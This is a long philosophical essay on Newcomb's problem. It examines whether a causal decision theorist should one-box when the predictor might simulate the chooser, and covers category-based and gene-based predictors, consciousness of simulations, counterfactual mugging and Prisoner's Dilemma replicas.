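The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran a small Newcomb experiment in 1992. They falsely told 40 people that a program from MIT had predicted their choice from their earlier answers in the session, and 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule using those earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

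It is harder to ensure that the agent's choice still indicates what is in the box. In a story Neal discusses, an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is one, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no new evidence about the box's contents, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both. A predictor can avoid this by using categories that people can't place themselves in, such as those defined by brain volume or gene variants. Neal proves that people with no evidence about their own category, and no other relevant information, should trust the predictor's overall accuracy whichever choice they make.

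### One forecast for everyone

Neal argues for two-boxing against this predictor by way of a simpler, "impersonal" problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. If most people in the population would take one box, it fills the opaque box for every participant. Otherwise it leaves every opaque box empty. Suppose the participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. People who start with even odds and consider themselves typical should then treat their own choice as evidence about the majority:

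P(80% take one box | I take one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT treats this case like one with a predictor that is 80% accurate. It recommends one-boxing, which has an expected payoff of $800,000, compared with $201,000 for two-boxing. Two-boxing has the lower expected payoff only because each participant's choice is evidence of what most people choose. But every participant's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the usual objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply.

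Within each category of the more elaborate predictor, too, everyone has the same chance of a full box whatever they choose, so two-boxers average $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers do better overall only because more of them belong to the categories for which the predictor usually fills the box. This seems to be the best reason to accept Neal's conclusion that two-boxing is right here.

A defender of EDT can reply that the agents don't know their category, so they can't use that comparison to estimate their own prospects, and that one-boxing has the better average return given what they do know. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price made this argument about a predictor that is 95% reliable, but it applies at any accuracy above EDT's threshold of 0.5005. If the defender is right, one-boxing is rational even when a modestly accurate predictor uses only categories and there is no simulation to provide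 a causal explanation, so simulation can't be the general reason why one-boxing is rational.

Neal's position also implies that the right choice can differ between two equally accurate predictors, which EDT's defenders will dislike. Suppose one predictor uses categories, the other is Neal's simulating predictor with the careless assistant, and each is right 77% of the time. Their records are indistinguishable, but by Neal's reasoning you should take both boxes with the first and only one with the second. A causal decision theorist should expect this, because only the simulating predictor gives you a chance of causing the box to be full.

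### Lesions and genes

A forecast can also match a choice because the two have a common cause. In the smoking lesion problem, as Ahmed presents it in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Susan believes that smoking is strongly correlated with lung cancer only because a lesion tends to cause both. She would prefer to smoke whether or not she will get cancer. Ahmed thinks she should smoke, and Neal knows of nobody who disagrees. She should also smoke according to CDT. On a simple application of EDT, she should abstain, since smoking would be bad news about her health.

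Defenders of EDT often answer with the "tickle defence". If the lesion works by giving Susan a desire to smoke, she gets evidence that she has the lesion when she notices the desire (the tickle). Smoking adds no further evidence, so EDT permits it. This defence is less useful in Newcomb's problem, where everyone wants the money and has the same beliefs about the set-up.

Neal therefore changes the story so that the lesion affects which decision theory people follow. Everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts, but people with the lesion tend to reason in a way that favours smoking. Susan then can't infer from her desire to smoke that she has the lesion, but deciding to smoke would be evidence that she does. Ahmed considers such a lesion absurd because a realistic one would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation. Ellery Eells argued that a common cause couldn't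 change which decision rule rational people use. Neal replies that we can imagine everyone knowing about the correlation, and that intelligent people have persisted in mistakes about decision theory for decades. He thinks Susan should still smoke.

John Pollock (2010) told a similar story about Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor relies on a gene with a "one-box" and a "two-box" variant. If you took a test and learned your variant, you would know what was probably in the box and would take both boxes. Pollock concludes that you should take both without the test, and shouldn't pay $500 for it. Ahmed objects that these are different problems, because your choice is a sign of what is in the box only if you haven't taken the test. Treating this difference as irrelevant assumes that EDT is wrong.

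Ahmed's reply is consistent, but it makes EDT's advice about the test odd. Neal thinks that under EDT, Susan should pay for a lesion test and then smoke whatever the result. This seems right only if wanting the test is a sign of good health. If wanting it indicates nothing about her health, EDT recommends against testing. In Pollock's story, suppose that the two variants are equally common and the predictor is 90% accurate. If you take the test, you will take both boxes whatever the result, so you expect $501,000. If you one-box without testing, you expect $900,000. EDT therefore recommends refusing the test even if it is free.

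A gene test, like a questionnaire, doesn't simulate anyone's deliberation, so the simulation argument can't justify one-boxing against a predictor that relies on a gene test, however accurate the test is.

### Predicting by proof

If the agent is a program, a predictor might be certain of its choice without running it. The predictor described earlier that searches for proofs about the agent's code works this way.

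Some proofs of this kind are hard to tell apart from simulation, because they work through every step of the agent's deliberation. Other proofs use a general property of the code. If a program always takes an option that is better in every possible state, whenever its acts can't affect which state it is in, a predictor can prove that the program will take both boxes without having to follow its reasoning. Similarly, a mathematician can prove that a sorting program will put any list in order without running it on every list.

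At least for programs, perfect accuracy doesn't always require simulation. Aaronson's argument is more convincing when the choice depends on a long, irregular calculation, like the letter count at the boxes, because there may be no proof much shorter than the calculation. Rice's theorem rules out a proof method that works for every program, so a predictor that had to be right about all agents would sometimes have to run them, and some might never finish.

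### Identifying with whatever matches your choice

To extend the simulation argument to all these predictors, Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps the agent should think it might be the prediction even if the predictor doesn't literally simulate it. They argue that whether an agent identifies with something ought to depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. So if the agent believes the prediction will match its act, perhaps it should treat the prediction as an exact copy of itself.

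Caspar Oesterheld considered a similar idea in *Naturalized induction* (2017), a post about how an agent could recognise itself in a physical description of the world. How it does so matters a great deal for CDT. In one of his examples, two similar agents with the same goals each have a button. Pressing agent 1's button produces 1 unit of value, and pressing agent 2's produces −50. You know that agent 1 is an instance of you. If you think that agent 2 is too, and that you could be either, then under CDT you should not press. If agent 2 is merely someone who will do the same as you, you should still not press under EDT, but you should under CDT, where control over another party's act counts only if you might be that party.

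Oesterheld considers saying that a physical process implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. He thinks this goes in the right direction, but he doesn't adopt it as an account of which processes are you. His counterexample is that merge sort, which divides a list into parts, sorts them and combines them, always gives the same output as insertion sort, which puts items into place one at a time, even though the two work very differently. He also suspects that there is no objective fact about which physical processes implement which algorithms. A comment under *Naturalized induction* cites Stuart Armstrong's opposing view that it shouldn't matter whether someone simulates you or just predicts you.

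The gene test shows how far the suggestion reaches. Suppose that an agent who takes one box with probability *p* believes that the gene-based predictor has filled the box with probability 0.1 + 0.8*p*. This satisfies the conditions for Generalised Generalised Thirding, the rule Cooper and colleagues devised for assigning self-locating beliefs without simulations. With a weight of 1 for the predictor, the agent gives a credence of one half to being in the predictor's place, where one-boxing would raise the chance of a full box by 0.8. CDT's gain from one-boxing is then

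½ × 800,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $399,500

The result would be the same for a predictor that ran one simulation and misread the simulation's choice 10% of the time. But in that case, the credence of one half corresponds to a chooser who may actually be facing the boxes and whose decision will affect what the predictor does. The gene-based predictor contains no such chooser, so the agent is assigning that credence to being a laboratory result.

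This no longer counts as simulation, because only the match between the prediction and the act remains. The suggestion also seems to prove too much. If Susan's choice is evidence about a lesion that affects decision rules, she could use the same method to suspect that she is in the lesion's place, which would give her a supposedly causal reason not to smoke. Most causal decision theorists would regard that as a mistake. A defender could restrict the suggestion to processes that match the agent's reasoning as well as its choice, but that would again exclude most of the predictors that don't simulate.

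### How well could anyone simulate a person?

Neal thinks that sorting people into categories would no longer be enough at an accuracy of around 99.99%. The predictor would need details of each brain, perhaps down to the strengths of individual synapses, and no earlier participant would be similar enough to provide useful statistics. It could use those details only by working out how that brain would operate. Someone's choice might depend on whether a memory happens to come back to them or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation, so the predictor would also have to simulate the room and keep the real one isolated from the outside world.

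This does not prove that accurate prediction requires simulation. If the choosers were all philosophers who had published firm opinions on Newcomb's problem, a predictor could do very well just by reading their papers. But they could guess how the predictor had used their opinions, like the graduate student who knows that her box is empty. Neal's claim is more plausible for people who are still undecided, or who can't tell what makes their choice predictable.

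Physics may also prevent perfect simulation. In a classical world, a predictor could in principle measure every molecule in a person as precisely as it liked without disturbing them, and then calculate what they would do. Quantum physics rules this out because, by the no-cloning theorem, nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing the original. Aaronson accepted in his comments that this might prevent the predictor from learning the state of a brain. He added that if it could learn the state, quantum randomness wouldn't remove the puzzle, since the predictor would need only the probabilities of the possible choices.

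A less exact copy might still be good enough if thought involves only coarse features of the brain, which a predictor could measure without disturbing the brain much. Neal says that nobody knows whether this is so. He guesses that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being quite similar to the participant, but that for some people this being would have a significant chance of choosing differently, because their decisions may be sensitive to the exact timing of a reaction or to small details of a memory.

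The simulation also has to finish before the real person begins to deliberate. If the computer can't run faster than real time, Neal notes that the predictor could instead slow down time for the participant, for example with a strong gravitational field. He calls such methods "utterly impractical".

These obstacles largely disappear if the participant is an AI running on an ordinary digital computer. Such computers are designed so that we can copy their states exactly, even though their hardware is subject to quantum effects. Neal describes a predictor that runs a duplicate of the AI in an identical artificial environment on a faster machine, and gets a perfect forecast before the original starts to deliberate. He considers this a different problem from Newcomb's, which is about how humans should choose, and doesn't assume that the right decision would be the same for an AI.

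## Could you know that you are not the simulation, and would a simulation care?

Even if the predictor runs an accurate simulation, the causal argument for one-boxing also requires that the agent be unable to tell that it is the real one, and that the simulation want the real agent to have the money. With the standard prizes, one-boxing is better whenever the agent's credence that it is the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001. An objection therefore has to justify a credence near zero or assume that the agent wants something else.

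### Would the simulation be conscious?

An agent facing the boxes can see them, feel the pencil in its hand and worry about the money. If simulations have no experiences, these experiences show that the agent is real, and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

Neal avoids this conclusion by assuming functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays. Pain is whatever state typically results from injury and leads to distress and attempts to escape. It doesn't matter whether neurons or computer chips play the role, so a detailed enough simulation of someone deliberating would be conscious. In his 2005 post, Aaronson imagines a reader who pinches themselves to prove they are real, and answers that the simulated reader does the same. Under functionalism, the simulated reader would also feel the pinch.

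John Searle's Chinese Room is a well-known argument against this view. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and produces sensible answers in Chinese by following rules for shuffling symbols. Searle concludes that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand Chinese either. Neal replies in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that the person and the room together form a system that does understand it. Searle's defenders then imagine the person memorising all the rules, and say we have no evidence of a second mind in anyone's head. Neal answers that this person would need to be about a billion times faster than an ordinary human, so our knowledge of ordinary humans tells us little about them. This is a reasonable defence of functionalism, but it doesn't show that functionalism is true.

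A philosophical "zombie" behaves like a conscious person but has no experiences. Neal grants that if the simulation is a zombie, and you know you aren't one, you know you aren't the simulation. He would then treat the predictor like one that sorts people into categories, and take both boxes. The zombie would reason the same way, wrongly conclude that it was conscious and therefore real, and take both boxes too. The real agent would be right about being real, and would leave with $1,000.

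This objection works only for someone who is almost sure that the simulation wouldn't be conscious, and few people can be that certain. Let f be the agent's credence that the simulation would be conscious. If it is, there are two conscious choosers, and if not, there is one. The agent's credence that it is the simulation is then f/2 for a halfer and f/(1 + f) for a thirder. One-boxing is better if f is above about 0.2% for the halfer, or 0.1% for the thirder.

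Some philosophers would refuse to put a number on such doubts. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, criticises Elga's rule of equal credence partly because such rules normally confuse risk with uncertainty. Having no idea which of two people you are is different from knowing that the odds are even. An agent who accepts this might use a range of credences instead of a single one. One-boxing is still better if the whole range is above 1 in 1,001. If the range goes down to zero, the agent needs another rule to decide.

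Even a functionalist may not know how many conscious beings there are when an exact duplicate of an AI runs in an identical environment. Neal asks whether the duplicate is a second conscious being or whether there is still only one, as with a computer that does every operation twice to correct hardware errors. If there is only one being, it can't be unsure which of the two it is. But it then makes its choice in both places, so by one-boxing it both causes the predictor to fill the box and takes the million. One-boxing is still the better choice by ordinary causation, and by a wider margin than if there were two beings.

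### What if the predictor says that you are real?

Perhaps a trustworthy predictor could settle the matter by telling the agent, "You are the real one." This depends on what the simulation hears.

Suppose the predictor assures the agent that they are not the simulation. If the simulation hears the same assurance, hearing it is no evidence of being real. If only the real agent hears it, the agent can be certain of being real, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. But then the predictor has simulated someone in a different situation. An agent who takes one box without the assurance and both boxes after hearing it would leave with $1,001,000, and the forecast would be wrong. To simulate how the agent will react to the assurance, the predictor has to give it to the simulation too. That would be a lie, so an agent who knows how the predictor works can't rely on the assurance.

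Elga deals with the same difficulty in his story about Dr. Evil. His enemies never send misleading messages, and in their letter to him they apologise for not addressing him by name because "our purpose prevents us" from doing so. Dr. Evil's duplicate is reading the same letter, so the enemies can't truthfully tell the reader which of the two he is.

In the intermediate case, every real agent hears the assurance and a simulation hears it with probability s. An agent who starts with even credences and then hears the assurance should have credence s/(1 + s) that it is the simulation. One-boxing is better if s is above 0.001, so the assurance makes two-boxing right only if the predictor almost never gives it to simulations.

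The agent's memories don't help either. Elga describes a man called O'Leary, locked in the trunk of his car, who knows that he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, having forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier awakening, but he wouldn't remember one at 2:00 either, so he can't tell which time it is. A simulated agent would likewise remember entering the building and meeting the predictor.

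The author of a thought experiment can simply stipulate that the agent is real and knows it. That is legitimate, but it restricts how the predictor can work. If the agent has good grounds for its certainty, a faithful simulation of the agent would have apparently identical grounds and would be mistaken. The predictor must therefore leave those grounds out of the simulation, or use some other method, such as categories or proofs. In either case the agent has no causal reason to take one box. (Twins who know which twin they are create a similar difficulty without anyone having to announce it.)

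### Does the argument change the problem?

Some critics say the simulation argument dodges Newcomb's problem, much as people dodge the trolley problem when they say they would shout a warning instead of choosing whether to divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one. These critics say that Newcomb's problem is about whether to choose an act for what it indicates or for what it causes, and that how the predictor works is irrelevant.

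Neal partly accepts this. One of his conditions for a Newcomb problem is that the participants are sure of the set-up, and he concedes that someone who wonders whether they are inside the predictor may not meet it. He replies that this condition would exclude any nearly perfect predictor, but that reply depends on his claim that only simulation could be that accurate. Predictors that prove things about programs don't refute the claim, because he also requires the participants to be human.

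The critics are right that EDT and CDT still conflict, because the theories disagree about a predictor that uses categories. Neal uses the simulation argument more narrowly. Many people find one-boxing most attractive when the predictor is almost never wrong. If only a simulation could be that accurate, they are right to take one box, but for a reason that CDT also recognises, so their intuition gives EDT no special support.

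He needs a different explanation for people who one-box against weaker predictors. He suggests that they engage in what Shafir and Tversky call "quasi-magical thinking", acting as though a choice could affect something already settled, without really believing it can. He thinks people are more prone to this when they don't know what connects their choice to the forecast. Most people in Shafir and Tversky's experiment took one box, although they had little reason to suspect they were inside the program that had supposedly predicted their choice.

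This makes it doubtful that one-boxers are usually responding, even vaguely, to the possibility of being simulated. A defender of EDT can explain their choices in both cases with one principle, whereas Neal needs two explanations. That counts in favour of EDT as a description of how people think, though people could be making the same mistake in both cases.

### What if a simulation cares only about itself?

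In the comments on *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, a lecture about free will, a reader asked what the simulated chooser would find on opening the box. Aaronson answered that it didn't matter, because he had assumed the simulation had no interests of its own. The simulation could find a million dollars, find nothing, or vanish as soon as it chose.

Cooper and colleagues build a similar assumption into their theorems. Their model has a single utility function, which values the final outcome the same way whichever position the agent turns out to occupy.

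Now suppose that the agent cares only about money it will receive itself, and that the predictor shuts the simulation down without paying it. If the agent is the simulation, its choice brings it nothing. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. With credence c that it is the simulation, CDT's gain from one-boxing is

c × 0 − (1 − c) × 1,000

At c = ½, this is −$500, and it is negative for every c below 1. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing again, while EDT still recommends one-boxing, as in the original problem. Against a perfect predictor, a real agent who takes one box can expect $999,000 more than one who takes both, so with a credence of one half in being real, EDT favors one-boxing by $499,500.

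But the original story doesn't specify what the simulation receives. Aaronson suggested that it might receive the same reward as the real agent, or the opposite one. The table gives CDT's calculation for an agent that cares only about its own reward and thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent.

| What the simulation receives | Its own gain from taking one box | CDT's overall gain from taking one box |
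|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | −$500 |
| The contents of simulated boxes, fixed before it chooses | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| The contents of simulated boxes, adjusted to match its choice | $999,000 | $499,000 |
| The same amount as the real agent | $1,000,000 | $499,500 |
| A loss equal to the real agent's winnings | −$1,000,000 | −$500,500 |

A commenter on Aaronson's 2005 post had something like the third possibility in mind. The commenter argued that the predictor in a simulated world can't be physically committed to anything, since it can wait for the choice before deciding what is in the boxes. Aaronson replied that, as far as the simulated chooser is concerned, simulated boxes must obey the same laws as real ones. His reply favours the second possibility, in which a self-regarding agent should take both boxes wherever it is.

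How a predictor treats its simulations can therefore determine what a self-regarding agent should do. Elga's Dr. Evil surrenders because his enemies will torture the duplicate if it doesn't surrender, and he might be the duplicate. Elga admits that Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as his own and due to be tortured if it surrendered. His enemies could respond with thousands of brains, and he with millions. Elga is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on this "brain race".

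Aaronson noticed that he couldn't easily accept both arguments. His solution to Newcomb's problem assumes that the copy shares the original's goals, but the threat to Dr. Evil works only if the copy has interests of its own. He suggested focusing on the real agent's earnings in Newcomb's problem because the problem specifies no others. This is a sensible way to read a puzzle, but it doesn't tell us what a simulation would want.

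Aaronson had also accidentally changed Elga's story so that the only danger to the duplicate is that the real Dr. Evil's attack will kill it. A reader called Vilhelm S pointed out that a selfish Dr. Evil should then attack. If he is the duplicate, pressing the button does nothing, and if he is the real one, somebody else dies. To hold back, he would need what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, which means assuming that everyone who reasons as you do will choose as you do, and making the choice that is best if everyone makes it. Aaronson replied that perfect clones can't choose differently, so superrationality is just ordinary rationality for them. A causal decision theorist would not accept this, because the match between the two choices doesn't mean that either causes the other. A selfish agent who expects to gain nothing if it is a simulation could still use Aaronson's argument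 for one-boxing, but it would then be relying on something other than ordinary causation.

### Is it coherent not to care?

Neal thinks a simulation without sympathy for the real agent would be "bizarre", and doubts that the attitude is coherent. It would require a concern for "me" that doesn't extend to people who resemble me, however closely. But who I am changes from minute to minute, so he argues that with this attitude I would have no reason to care about my future self. Since all the effects of a decision lie in the future, an egoist of this kind would have no selfish reason to prefer one choice to another.

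An egoist can answer that your future self does more than resemble you. It will remember today and live with its consequences. The real agent and the simulated one share a past, but the real agent will remember nothing that happened in the simulation, and neither is the other's future. Someone could therefore understandably care, as Dr. Evil does, about the person who will continue their present life but not about a counterpart who won't.

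Neal also points out that the simulation can never be sure it isn't the real agent. This gives it a reason to care about what happens if it is real, but the calculation for a self-regarding agent already includes that. So his argument doesn't seem to prove that indifference is incoherent. It does show that a self-regarding agent's goals would change when the predictor copied it. Before the copying, such an agent wants the simulation to take one box, because only the real agent will live to spend the money. Once it might be the simulation, it prefers to take both. This brings back the conflict between the best plan and the best act, which the simulation argument had removed.

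His claim that indifference would be unrealistic is more convincing. Until the scan, the simulation and the real agent had the same life. If the agent wanted the money for its children, the simulation would remember the same children and presumably want them to have it. A little sympathy is enough. If the simulation values a dollar for the real agent at w dollars of its own, CDT's gain from one-boxing at even credences is

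½ × w × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000

This is positive if w is above 0.001, so the simulation needs to value a dollar for the real agent at just over a tenth of a cent.

Doubts that are too small to matter separately can still matter together. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the simulation is conscious, has heard an assurance that only 10% of simulations hear, and as a simulation would value the real agent's dollar at five cents. Each figure would be well above the threshold of 0.001 if it were the only doubt. But a thirder multiplies the three and gets 0.0005, which is below the threshold, so a thirder should take both boxes.

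Neal's conditions create a further difficulty for him, because they require participants to care only about the money they get and to have no motive to affect what others receive. If the simulation counts as a separate participant, its sympathy for the real agent breaks these rules, but if both count as the same participant, it is harder to say that each makes its own choice. Neal could reply that the rules exist to exclude outside motives, such as concern for the predictor's finances, and that the simulation wants what the real agent wants. That seems fair, but it makes shared goals part of the problem's description, as they already were in Aaronson's version.

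Copies' attitudes to one another also matter in other problems. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) looks for the correct decision in problems such as Sleeping Beauty without first calculating a self-locating probability. He finds that agents decide differently depending on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards each other.

In the online puzzle *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, an original player and her simulated copies are identical egoists who each care only about the money they themselves receive. Pressing a button marked "sim" gets the original $10 instead of $9, and gets a copy $2 instead of $1. If we look only at these payments, a player gains a dollar by pressing it whoever she is, so she doesn't need to estimate the chance that she is a copy. A self-regarding agent in Newcomb's problem whose simulation gets nothing doesn't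 need to estimate that chance either, because taking both boxes gets it $1,000 more if it is real and makes no difference to it if it is a simulation.

### What if there is no real agent?

Anyone who takes seriously the possibility of being simulated might also suspect that the predictor has invented the whole situation, with no actual participant and no actual money. Neal sets this worry aside, but he admits in a footnote that it "would in reality loom large" for anyone who knew that the predictor could simulate their thoughts.

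For an agent who cares about real money, this doubt lowers the stakes but doesn't change the choice. Let z be the agent's credence that there is no real agent, and suppose it divides the rest evenly between being the real agent and being its simulation. If there is no real agent, neither choice earns anyone real money, so the expected gain from one-boxing under CDT is (1 − z) × $499,500. Even at z = 0.99, that is $4,995. One-boxing is better as long as the agent's credence that it is a simulation with a real counterpart is more than one-thousandth of its credence that it is real.

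Elga gives a reason to keep z low. He thinks it reasonable to give very little credence to the possibility that the world is very different from what you believe, even if your evidence can't rule it out. His rule of equal credence applies only to doubts about your own place in the world. An agent who knows that the predictor has simulated a real chooser can therefore think that it is quite likely to be the simulation, but that it is very unlikely that no real chooser exists.

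This is less reassuring if the agent's only evidence that there is a real chooser comes from the predictor. The predictor would be especially suspect if it seemed to know the agent's mind without having examined it, because it might have created the agent from scratch.

A predictor's record may also have a more ordinary explanation. In the comments on Aaronson's lecture, a reader called Matt considered someone who claims to have predicted 100 choices correctly. If each guess had an even chance of being right, the probability of doing this by luck would be only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But Matt added that most people might choose the same way. If 90% of people take one box, someone who always guesses "one box" gets 100 right in a row about once in 38,000 attempts. Matt said he would take one box because he thought it more likely that the supposed predictor was using a trick, secretly moving the money after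 the choice. If he is right, one-boxing pays by ordinary causation, without prediction or simulation.

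## Does the reframing still work in harder Newcomb-type problems?

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't tell whether it is the real chooser or the simulation. In other problems, the agent can see what the predictor has done, or knows how a coin landed, or faces another person with a different name instead of a predictor. A causal reasoner can still reach the better outcome in most of these cases, but only with extra assumptions.

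### Two transparent boxes

Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing the money, will take that box alone. The agent sees $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other. Its choice can't be evidence about contents it can already see, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. Neal reports that advocates of both theories widely accept this. The best policy is still to leave the thousand, because agents with that policy find the million and all others find that box empty.

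Now suppose that the predictor shows a simulation of the agent a full box, and fills the real one only if the simulation takes one box. Consider an agent whose policy is to take both boxes whenever it sees a full one:

1. The simulation sees a full box and takes both.
2. The predictor therefore leaves the real box empty.
3. The real agent never sees a full box.
4. An agent with this policy that does see a full box must be the simulation.
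5. By taking one box instead, it would cause the predictor to fill the real box, and the real agent would be $1,000,000 richer.

The agent therefore has a causal reason to abandon its policy. Once it does, it can no longer be sure that it is the simulation, but it has no reason to change back. Let p be the probability that it takes one box on seeing a full one. The simulation always sees a full box, and the real agent sees one with probability p, so a thirder's credence in being the simulation is 1/(1 + p). If a real agent that finds an empty box at least takes the thousand, CDT's gain from taking one box is

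(1,000,000 − 2,000p) / (1 + p)

This falls from $1,000,000 at p = 0 to $499,000 at p = 1 but stays positive, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take one box on seeing the million. Cooper and colleagues prove a general result for agents that might observe different things, such as a full box or an empty one. If the dependence function is smooth enough, the ex ante optimal policy is still ratifiable when the agent considers its response to one observation at a time and holds the others fixed.

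One objection is that two-boxing in front of an empty box is just as consistent with accurate prediction. Take an agent that one-boxes when the box is full and two-boxes when it is empty. As Neal points out, the predictor will be right about this agent whichever forecast it makes. If it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty, the agent takes both. The predictor's accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether the agent ends up with a million or a thousand. The simulation model settles this only by stipulating that the simulated agent sees a full box.

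If the simulation sees an empty box instead, the advice changes. An agent that sees an empty box might be the simulation, and leaving the thousand could cause the predictor to fill the real box. An agent that sees a full box knows that it is real and takes both. This policy earns $1,001,000 and makes the forecast wrong. Neal notes that no predictor can be right about someone who takes both boxes when the million is there and leaves the thousand when it isn't. An agent that thinks the simulation is equally likely to see a full box or an empty one does best to take one box in either case.

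Insisting that the agent looking at the million is the real one doesn't help, because if the predictor never makes mistakes, a real agent who sees the million will take one box and has nothing left to decide.

### Counterfactual mugging

In the counterfactual mugging puzzle, the predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks the agent for $100. After heads, it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if it forecasts that the agent would have paid after tails. The predictor tells the agent that the coin landed tails and asks for the $100.

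Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average. Once the agent knows the coin landed tails, paying seems to achieve nothing. It can't cause the agent to receive the million and isn't evidence that the agent will, so under both EDT and CDT the agent should refuse.

The mathematics student who rediscovered the simulation argument and posted it on LessWrong also applied it here. The student assumed that the predictor bothers to make a forecast only after heads. It does so by simulating the agent, telling the simulation that the coin landed tails and asking for $100. Anyone who hears the request is then either the real agent after tails or the simulation after heads. With even credence in each, CDT values paying at

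½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 100 = $499,950

Refusing has a value of zero. This figure matches the value of the policy because there is exactly one chooser whichever way the coin lands, which is also why halfers and thirders agree about the credences.

Thirders and halfers disagree if the predictor runs the simulation before the toss, because there are then two choosers after tails and one after heads. A thirder expects to gain $333,300 by paying, and a halfer expects to gain $499,975. Both should pay, because with these stakes an agent should pay whenever its credence in being a simulation whose coin lands heads is more than one ten-thousandth of its credence in being real.

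It matters more whether the agent can rule out being the simulation. If the predictor ran its simulation last year from a scan made then, an agent that remembers the past year knows it is real, unless the predictor gave the simulation invented memories of that year. Similarly, if the simulation heard the request in a laboratory, an agent that hears it in the street knows it is real and so has no causal reason to pay.

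The simulation must also believe that the coin landed tails, when in fact it landed heads or hasn't been tossed yet. But the puzzle usually assumes the agent knows the result. An agent that is certain the coin landed tails before the request can't be a simulation whose choice matters, so it should refuse. The calculation therefore supports paying only if the agent doubts what the predictor has told it. If an equally accurate predictor used categories or proofs instead of a simulation, paying would be just as good a policy, but the agent would have no causal reason to pay.

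### The other prisoner as a replica

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that each prisoner in the Prisoner's Dilemma serves as a replica of the other, although nobody runs a simulation. In his version, two separated prisoners can each take $1,000, which he calls "ratting", and each also receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other doesn't rat. The payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice replacing the prediction.

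Lewis reaches this conclusion by removing what he considers inessential from Newcomb's problem. The forecast need not come before the choice, since all that matters is that the agent can't affect it. Nobody has to make a forecast at all, as long as the million depends on the outcome of some process that could have been used to make one. His best example is a replica of the agent facing a replica of the choice. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. The easiest kind to find is another person in the same predicament.

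EDT can recommend not ratting even when the other prisoner is a poor replica of the agent. Lewis averages two probabilities that the prisoners choose alike, one given that the agent rats and the other given that the agent doesn't. If r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, EDT recommends not ratting when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2. With these prizes the threshold is 0.5005, the same as in Newcomb's problem. Lewis would rat however alike the prisoners were, for the same reason that he would take both boxes.

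José Luis Bermúdez has disputed Lewis's claim that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same, and *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes, 2013) defends Lewis against him. One of Bermúdez's arguments, from a 2018 paper that Neal discusses, is that a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma by definition knows nothing about the other player's choice, whereas the forecast in Newcomb's problem is correlated with the agent's choice. Neal replies that this dispute is about words and doesn't determine what the prisoners should do.

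Neal himself objects that the Prisoner's Dilemma has no individual predictions. In his example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. At the last minute, each learns that she could change her payment to send $1,000 to herself instead. If Sue's choice predicts Alice's because they are the same type of person, it predicts the choice of Mary, another embezzler of that type, equally well. Neal therefore compares the case to his impersonal problem, in which the predictor fills everyone's box or nobody's.

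EDT can still recommend cooperating, since Alice's choice is evidence about what people like Sue do. Suppose Alice's prior knowledge is equivalent to having watched 2a such people, half of whom cooperated. Her own cooperation then raises her probability that Sue will cooperate by 1/(4a + 2). This is enough for EDT to recommend cooperating unless she has seen the equivalent of about 1,000 cases or more. But if the embezzlers are paired at random, those who cooperate end up $1,000 poorer on average than those who defect. Cooperators end up richer on average only if people mostly meet members of their own group and some groups are more cooperative than others, and Alice can't change her group by cooperating.

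This reply works well when the prisoners are strangers, but less well in the extreme case Lewis also allows, where the other prisoner is a perfect replica. A perfect replica of Alice would match Alice's choice but not necessarily Mary's, so its choice would be an individual prediction.

### Twins who know which twin they are

Suppose, then, that Alice and Sue are twins who always reason alike. The payoffs stay the same, and each wants only her own gain. Even now, the simulation argument doesn't apply. Alice knows that she is Alice, and Sue deliberates as Sue about Sue's money. Making Alice forget her name wouldn't be enough either, as CDT's calculations show:

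| What Alice believes and wants | CDT's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|
| She is Alice and wants Alice to have the money | −$1,000 |
| She is equally likely to be either twin, and wants the money for whichever twin she is | −$1,000 |
| She is equally likely to be either twin, and wants Alice to have the money even if she is Sue | $499,500 |

A twin who cooperates loses $1,000, and only her sister can benefit. A causal reasoner therefore cooperates only if she thinks she might be in Sue's position while still wanting what Alice wants. Cooper and colleagues build this into their example of the twins and the sleeping medication by modeling one twin as running simulations of the other. A simulation of Dorothea inside Theodora would naturally want Dorothea to do well, but the story doesn't require Theodora to contain such a simulation.

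Sue arguably simulates Alice when she imagines Alice's reasoning to guess what Alice will do, but this gives Alice a causal reason to cooperate only if Sue acts on her guess. If Sue follows CDT, she defects whatever she expects Alice to do, so the imagined Alice has no effect on Sue's choice.

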